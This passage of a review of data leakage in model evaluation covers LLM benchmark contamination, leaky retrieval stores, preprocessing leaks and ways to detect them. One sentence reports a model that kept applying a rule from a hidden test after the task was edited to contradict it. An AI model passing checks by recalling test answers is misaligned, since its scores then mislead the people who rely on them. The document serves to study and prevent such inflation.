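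The publication date can also put cases in the wrong group. A fix may be public for months before the vulnerability's register entry appears, so a vulnerability in the "later" group can still have its fix in the pretraining data. The publication date is safer for a time split, but a contamination audit needs the earliest date on which anyone could have read the answer.

### Tests made after the cutoff

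Test cases that are newer than the model remove the problem. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection with Gemini 3 Pro, used a dataset several years older than the model's cutoff. As a check, the researchers collected nearly 5,000 malicious programs first seen in 2026, more than a year after the cutoff, and got comparable results. The check measured recall on new malware, so it provides little evidence about false alarms on new harmless programs.

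A comparison between old and new cases is more convincing if the two groups are otherwise alike. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested how often an AI agent could reproduce known Linux kernel bugs. Bugs that depend on the timing of events were much harder for the agent, so the researchers first checked that these were about equally common before and after the cutoff (24.1% and 23.8%). They found no effect of the cutoff. But there were only 58 earlier bugs, and the success rate on them, 48% at one setting, has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from memory.

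Other comparisons have more limited data. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had 16 combinations of agent, model and task from after the cutoff, but they involved only three vulnerabilities. A pooled success rate would count those three repeatedly and would not separate the effect of a task's recency from that of its difficulty. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of understanding online discussions, found no consistent advantage on old threads, but its old threads came from Stack Exchange and its new ones from Hacker News, so a difference between the sites could hide an effect of date.

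It can also be hard to find out when a model's training data ends. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) used vulnerabilities disclosed in September and October 2025 but could not establish the models' exact cutoffs. It takes some reassurance from every model missing one flaw that was already public. This is weak evidence, because a model can fail to recall a flaw that was in its training data.

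Test cases can also become outdated, because those dated after one model's training cutoff may fall before a newer model's. In JavaVulBench, 10,623 test cases are dated after GPT-4o's cutoff, but only 4,945 are dated after Claude Sonnet 4's. The number shrinks as newer models have later cutoffs, so the developers have to keep adding cases.

### Private tests

A private test can stay unseen for longer. SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark run by Scale Labs, has 731 public tasks and 276 from the private code of 18 startups. To reduce the risk of contamination, Scale Labs took the public tasks from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their source code.

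According to Morph, a software vendor that republishes the scores, every model does worse on the private tasks. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, passed 61.5% of the public tasks and 51.5% (±5.5 points) of the private ones. That drop is probably too large to be chance, but the startup code in the private tasks may just be harder to work with.

The licences did not keep SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks out of training data altogether. OpenAI's probe found some contamination, though less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI recommended the benchmark for a time, then withdrew the recommendation because reviewers estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken, for example by hidden tests that contradicted the instructions (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Flaws like these make contamination worse, because a model that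 remembers the original fix can pass a test that nobody could pass from the instructions alone. Outsiders can't check a private test for such flaws. A private test also becomes less private with use, since running a company's model through its online service gives the company a copy of the tasks.

### Searching for overlap

Anyone who has the pretraining data can search it for test records with the methods used to find near-duplicates. Most outsiders don't have it, so they search public sources or prompt the model. *AgentSeal*, a tool for auditing SWE-Bench Pro, searches public code for the tasks and their fixes. Its makers note that finding them does not prove that any model memorised them.

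Questioning a model to find out whether it has seen a test set can give false alarms. WinoGrande, one of the 20 benchmarks that Qin and colleagues tested, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can work out the other. The test flagged between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked for all four models, including two that showed almost no leakage elsewhere, so the researchers don't count these matches as evidence. Some detectors check whether a model can complete a test item from its first part, but *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites work in which models completed passages word for word without having trained on them.

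Contamination can also be missed, because a base model can look clean and still pass on an advantage to models built from it. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), researchers put test items into the pretraining data of small models. The models' test scores rose, then fell back to the level of a clean model as pretraining continued. After further training on similar tasks, the contaminated models were again more than 2 points ahead in all but one case. *How Much Is Left Matters* also cites work in which a short stage of reinforcement learning hid earlier contamination from detectors.

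Developers can drop the items that a search flags. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this for the headline scores of Claude Opus 4.7 on several SWE-bench versions. Such a score still includes any items that the model memorised and the search missed.

### Rewriting the test items

If a model has memorised an answer, changing the question should make the memory useless, and the evidence mostly supports this. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers deliberately inserted test items into the pretraining data, and the models' gains did not carry over to minimally changed versions of those items.

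Qin and colleagues repeated an experiment by Lo and Lo that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changed tasks may be harder, which would account for part of the drop. Memorization can also lower the score on changed tasks. Qin and colleagues cite a report in which Kimi K3.1 kept applying a rule from a hidden test after researchers had edited the task to contradict it. The drop can therefore be larger than the amount by which memorization inflated the original score.

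Rewriting only part of a task doesn't remove all of the leakage. For SWE Atlas, experts wrote new task descriptions, but the original code changes are still public. The agents' successful solutions had little in common with those changes, so the agents probably weren't copying them word for word, but they could still have remembered which approach worked.

### Prompts and retrieval stores as training data

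A model can also learn the answers after training. Developers often put solved examples in the prompt, and some use retrieval, in which a program searches a store of documents for those most relevant to the case and adds them to the prompt. The model uses the labels in these examples and documents to make its prediction, so all of this material counts as training data and the split has to cover it too.

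A retrieval store makes the usual leaks worse, because the search returns the items most similar to the test case. In the C and C++ data of Ouchebara and Dupont, a random split put the fixed versions of half of the vulnerable test functions in the training set. If that training set were the store, the search would tend to find the fixed version and put it in the prompt.

Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, measured how much a leaking retrieval store can raise a score. They compared retrieval-based vulnerability detectors, filling the stores from PrimeVul's training set, which is older than its test set. Vul-RAG, which retrieves descriptions of past flaws and their fixes, did best with the model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which got 22% of the pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions right. When the researchers deliberately built the store from the test set instead,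 the same model got 66% right. The gain depended on the model, and Llama-3.2-3B reached only 13% even with the answers in the store.

*VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) limits its retrieval store by date. One part of the store has 173,070 entries from the public vulnerability register, and the system can retrieve only those with both an earlier publication date and an earlier register number than the function it is examining. The other part contains rules that a model derived from 1,338 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, all disclosed before PrimeVul's test period. For a 2022 flaw in the image program ImageMagick, the system found information that an analyst could also have read at the time, about flaws from 2015 and 2016 in which the same program had trusted the image sizes stated in a file.

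Using DeepSeek-V3, VulInstruct reached an F1 of 45.0% on PrimeVul, compared with 33.9% for the best other method. The date limits apply to VulInstruct's store of rules but don't restrict what the model learned in pretraining. PrimeVul appeared in March 2024, and Szolnoki and Antal put DeepSeek-V3's cutoff at July 2024, so the model could have read about every flaw in the test. The best other method used the same model, which makes the 11-point lead more trustworthy than the 45.0%. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the rules in the store, so information it learned from after the test period could have entered rules based on older documents.

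The store also has to match the intended use. VulInstruct prioritizes past flaws in the same project, which is reasonable for a tool that will scan projects with a long public record. To forecast its performance on a new customer's private code, developers would have to remove the test project's history from the store as well.

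## Which leaks survive a correct split, and how are they found?

Developers who hold out whole projects, order the records by date and remove every copy can still overstate a model's performance if they let test records influence a step before training. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, show this with random data. They generate 200 records with 10,000 random features each and assign the labels by chance, so no model can be expected to get more than half of new records right. They use all 200 records to pick the 25 features that best match the labels, then train a model on 150 records and test it on the other 50. Its test accuracy is 0.76.

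The split is correct, but the feature selection used the labels of all 200 records. Over 200 records, a random feature typically has a correlation of about 1/√200, or 0.07, with random labels. The best 25 of 10,000 features reach about 0.23 by luck. The test records helped to pick them, so the correlations hold in the test set too. A model that combined 25 features of correlation r perfectly would have a test accuracy of about

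$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{25}\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right) = \Phi(1.2) \approx 0.88$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The actual model gets 0.76, having only 150 records to learn from. On new records the correlations disappear and accuracy falls to 0.5. Choosing the features from the 150 training records alone would have shown this.

The damage from selecting features on all the data depends on the number of features per record. Roth found that it raised AUC by only 0.001 on average across 72 datasets with fewer features than records. Across 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten records, it raised AUC by 0.018 on average and by as much as 0.10.

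### Processing steps that use all the data

Scaling is a milder case. Developers subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation so that all features have a similar range. If they compute the average over training and test records together, the test records move it slightly, which shifts every training value of that feature by the same small amount. Filling in missing values with a typical value, called imputation, leaks in the same way if that value is computed from all the records.

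For text and code, developers often build a vocabulary of the words or names that the model will count, sometimes weighting each by how many records contain it. If they build it from all the data, it includes names that occur only in the test projects, whereas a new project would contain names missing from it.

None of these steps uses the labels, which is probably why they usually do little harm. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared correct and leaky versions of several steps on eight datasets, using three kinds of model and five random splits. The table shows the average change in AUC from each leak.

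| Step performed on all the data | Uses labels | Sharma | Roth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | no | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filling gaps with the median | no | −0.001 | – |
| Feature selection | yes | +0.019 | +0.001 to +0.018 |
| Target encoding | yes | +0.024 | +0.021 |

Sharma added pure noise features for the last two tests, so the columns measure slightly different things. Both studies used random splits, in which training and test records have nearly the same distribution. If the test set is a new project or a later year, its averages may differ a lot from those of the training data, and scaling could leak more. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich, 2019) shows that rescaling, merging rare categories and dropping features that vary little can bias cross-validation estimates considerably, up or down.

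Jaeger, Tierney and Simon (2020), in *When to Impute?*, found that imputing missing values before cross-validation made performance estimates optimistic but less variable, so overall they were closer to the true performance on external data. Their imputation ignored the labels, unlike the imputation that misled Muchlinski and colleagues in the civil war study.

#### Target encoding

Target encoding replaces a category with the share of its records that are positive. For example, developers might replace each commit's author with the share of that author's commits that were faulty. If an author has one commit in the training set and one in the test set, and the encoding is computed on all the data, half of the test commit's encoded value comes from its own label. Sharma tested this with a random category unrelated to the label. The leak added 0.059 to AUC with about two records per category,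 0.029 with five and 0.006 with fifty.

A grouped split does not prevent leaks from features computed with the held-out labels. In Korkmaz's worked example, the folds keep each person's records together, and a model trained on the ordinary features has an AUC of 0.54. Adding each person's average label as a feature raises the AUC to 0.92 on the same folds. A correct encoding, computed only from the training folds, would have no information about the held-out people and would give them all the same value.

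#### Features that stand in for the label

Some features leak however carefully developers process them, like the hypertension drugs in the study that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. Suppose a vulnerability dataset records how many times developers have edited each function up to today. Every function labelled vulnerable has at least one edit, its security fix, while many safe functions have none. The count would predict the label in every project and every year, but a new vulnerability has no fix to count yet. No split reveals the problem, because the feature works equally well in training and testing.

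Research on detecting autism may contain a leak that survives a correct split. According to *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, recent models detect autism from brain scans with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.80, while studies that add questionnaire data report accuracies of 95% to 100%. Clinicians diagnose autism by observing behaviour, so questionnaire answers about the same behaviour may largely restate the diagnosis.

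### Five leaks measured side by side

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, measured the effects of several leaks on the same brain scans. They divided the brain into 268 regions and measured how closely activity in each pair of regions moved together, giving 35,778 features per person. They then used a linear model on the best 5% of these features to predict a person's age, score on a reasoning test and score for attention problems.

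The table shows results for one dataset of 424 to 605 young people. The first row is the median correlation between predicted and actual values under a correct procedure, and the other rows show how much each leak changed it.

| Procedure | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Features selected on all the data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| 20% of participants duplicated | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
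| Relatives on both sides of the split | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Differences between scanning sites corrected on all the data | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Influence of other variables removed on all the data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

The leaks distorted the results most where the true signal was weakest. The scans are almost useless for predicting attention problems, yet leaky feature selection produced a correlation of 0.48, which would look like a real finding. Rosenblatt and colleagues cite a 2017 paper on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. When other researchers removed this leak, the paper's model had no predictive power. The paper had been cited 254 times by then and has since been retracted.

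The size of these small effects depends on the data. Of the 605 participants, 471 had no relatives in the dataset. When the researchers used only pairs of twins from another dataset, ignoring family ties added 0.02 to 0.04. They also expect site correction to matter a great deal if all the patients come from one site and all the healthy people from another.

The effect of a leak varies more in small samples. In runs with 100 participants, putting relatives on both sides of the split changed the reasoning score by anything from −0.34 to +0.25, compared with −0.12 to +0.13 for 400 participants. A leak that is harmless on average may therefore still distort the result of a single small study.

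A leak can also change what a model appears to have learned. The weights of models with leaky feature selection correlated at only 0.39 to 0.72 with those of the correct models, so anyone using the weights to learn which brain connections matter would get a different answer.

### Checks on a finished dataset

A quick first check is to run the nearest-neighbour classifier from the malware study. If it scores nearly as well as the model, resemblance between the two sets could explain most of the model's score. A low score doesn't prove that the sets are well separated, because the most similar training record may be a function's own fixed version, which has the opposite label. A score much worse than guessing is therefore also a warning.

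It is just as easy to test how well the group alone predicts the label, using a baseline that ignores the function itself and predicts the most common label among its project's training records. In the ten-project example, this baseline gets 90% under a random split, so a model with 91% has shown almost no skill beyond recognising projects. The baseline can only test groups recorded in the dataset, so if the label depends on the author and there is no author field, it will miss the leak. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for brain scans, using a model that gets only covariates (other variables recorded about each person).

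A model can use the project as a shortcut only if its input reveals the project. Developers can check this by training a classifier to predict the project from the same features, as Fomin did for the sources of prompts. High accuracy is a problem only if projects also differ in their share of positive examples and the same projects appear on both sides of the split. Low accuracy is only weak evidence against a shortcut, since a stronger classifier might do better.

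Scoring the model under successively coarser splits (by record, file, commit and project) helps to locate a leak. A sharp drop from one split to the next suggests that the leak comes from related records that the finer split divides between training and test data but the coarser split keeps together. Gurov used this method to trace his leak to lines added in the same commit. The training sets need to be equally large, or part of the drop will come from having less data. Part of it may also arise because functions from unseen projects are harder to classify. A feature that stands in for the label can inflate the score under every split, so the absence of a drop does not rule out this kind of leak.

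Developers can also group the test records by their distance to the nearest training record and score each group separately, as the Refnd team did for peptides. This takes no retraining, and it lets them adjust the forecast for a customer's data. Suppose 60% of the test functions have a close relative in training, and a model is right on 90% of those and 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 78%. If only 10% of a customer's functions have a close relative in training, the forecast is 63%. However, the groups may be small, the distant records may be harder for other reasons, and the result depends on how distance is measured.

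#### Shuffling the labels

Alve's test can also expose leaks. It shuffles the labels and reruns the whole analysis, and without a leak the average score should be no better than guessing. In the noise example, the accuracy would stay far above 0.5 because of the leak in feature selection.

How to shuffle depends on the labels. If all of a patient's records have the same diagnosis, one shuffles the diagnoses among patients, as Alve did. A model that recognises patients will then still score highly under a random split, even though the diagnoses are meaningless. Shuffling record by record would break up the shared labels and hide this leak.

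Functions in the same project can have different labels, so shuffling the labels within each project preserves its share of vulnerable functions. In the ten-project example, a model that recognises projects still gets about 90% under a random split after this shuffle. If the real model had scored 92%, at most about two points would come from the code itself.

Shuffling the labels can't detect a feature that stands in for the label, because it breaks the link between the two. It also misses copies unless all the copies in a cluster receive the same shuffled label. If b of B shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1), so 4 out of 999 gives 0.005. A low p-value shows that the model beats chance, but this could be due to real skill or a leak.

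### Tools

The R package bioLeak automates some of these checks. Korkmaz tested a quick version of the shuffling check, which trains the model once and compares its predictions with shuffled labels, on 9,000 simulated datasets. When the features carried no real information, the check raised a false alarm on 7.8% of the clean datasets (those without leakage), against a target of 5%. It caught 85% to 100% of the cases where the features included a noisy copy of the label or the average label of a person or batch. When the features did carry real information, it raised an alarm on 84% of the clean datasets, because a model without leakage also beats chance. By default, the package retrains the model for every shuffle, which corrects the false-alarm rate but still can't distinguish skill from leakage.

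The package also scans for single features that predict the label almost perfectly. This scan found the noisy copy of the label in all 50 simulated runs but none of the weaker leaks. A joint scan of all the features flagged 74% of the leaky runs and 6% of the clean ones.

Korkmaz then predicted three-year survival from gene activity in 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies. AUC was 0.682 with whole studies held out, 0.717 with a random split, and 0.810 after he deliberately added three leaking features. One of these was the label plus random noise, and the single-feature scan missed it because it scored 0.54, far below the 0.9 threshold. The joint scan flagged leakage (p = 0.01).

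The search for near-duplicates found 21,435 similar pairs across the split even with whole studies held out. Korkmaz argues that they don't inflate that score, because copies within a study stay together. But these pairs must come from different studies, so his argument does not cover them. They make up about 1% of all pairs, and some may be similar samples rather than copies.

#### Reading the code instead of the data

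The detector by Yang and colleagues uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to follow each dataset through a notebook (a document that mixes code with its results). It treats operations on one row at a time as safe and operations that combine rows, such as averaging, as suspicious. It reports a leak if a combined result that involves test rows reaches the training step. It also reports test rows that end up in training, for instance by oversampling before the split, and notebooks that evaluate repeatedly on the same data without a separate final test.

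"Data Leakage in Notebooks: Static Detection and Better Processes" describes a tool that looks for leaks by analysing a notebook's code without running it. In 100 notebooks labelled by hand, 40 of the 41 leaks it reported were real, and it missed 19 others. It reported at least one leak in 29.6% of 107,603 public notebooks on GitHub, and in 16.2% of the tutorials among them. The true overall share may well be higher, since 40 of the 100 hand-labelled notebooks had a leak. However, some warnings about repeated testing may be false, because a final test set can exist outside the notebook.

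These leaks are hard to spot by eye. On average, 293 lines of code lay between the leaking step and model training. Machine-learning libraries offer pipelines, which fit every processing step they contain on the training data only, but just 5.5% of the notebooks used them. Of those, 18.1% still had a processing leak, often because developers left some steps outside the pipeline.

*LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) brings this kind of analysis into a code editor and suggests fixes. Its developers tried it on 31 files and with three users, and did not measure its accuracy separately. The leaks that such tools find do not necessarily inflate scores. When Yang and colleagues corrected leaks in some of the notebooks, accuracy often barely changed. Their detector also can't find features that stand in for the label or records that a model's developers grouped wrongly, because finding either requires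 knowing what the data mean.

### What a paper should state about its split

Baygin and colleagues offer a 14-item checklist. The table applies most of the items to a hypothetical vulnerability detector and adds rows on copies and pretraining.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | C functions in projects that the model has not seen |
| Records and groups | 20,000 functions from 100 projects, the largest with 6% of the functions |
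| Split | 60 projects for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing, with a published list of each |
| Copies | The detector and similarity threshold, and the number of records removed |
| Labels | The number of vulnerable and safe functions in each set, and where the safe ones come from |
| Processing | Vocabulary, scaling and feature selection fitted on the training projects only |
| Choices | 30 settings and the alarm threshold, chosen by F1 on the validation projects |
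| Pretraining | The model's cutoff, and the share of test vulnerabilities published before it |
| Use of the test set | How many times anyone saw its scores |
| Result | Counts of right and wrong predictions, and a margin of error from resampling projects |

Researchers should state how they calculated a margin of error, because the usual method is unreliable. Roth computed 95% confidence intervals from the scores of five folds in the standard way, dividing their standard deviation by √5. Only 55% of the intervals contained the score on a large held-out half of the same dataset. Without this division, about 87% did.

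A completed checklist can still be wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed similar information sheets for models, and Rosenblatt and colleagues point out that such a sheet is hard to verify if the researchers can't share their data. Publishing the code lets readers look for processing leaks. Publishing each held-out prediction with its true label and project lets readers recompute the score for each project, or at a different prevalence, without retraining the model.
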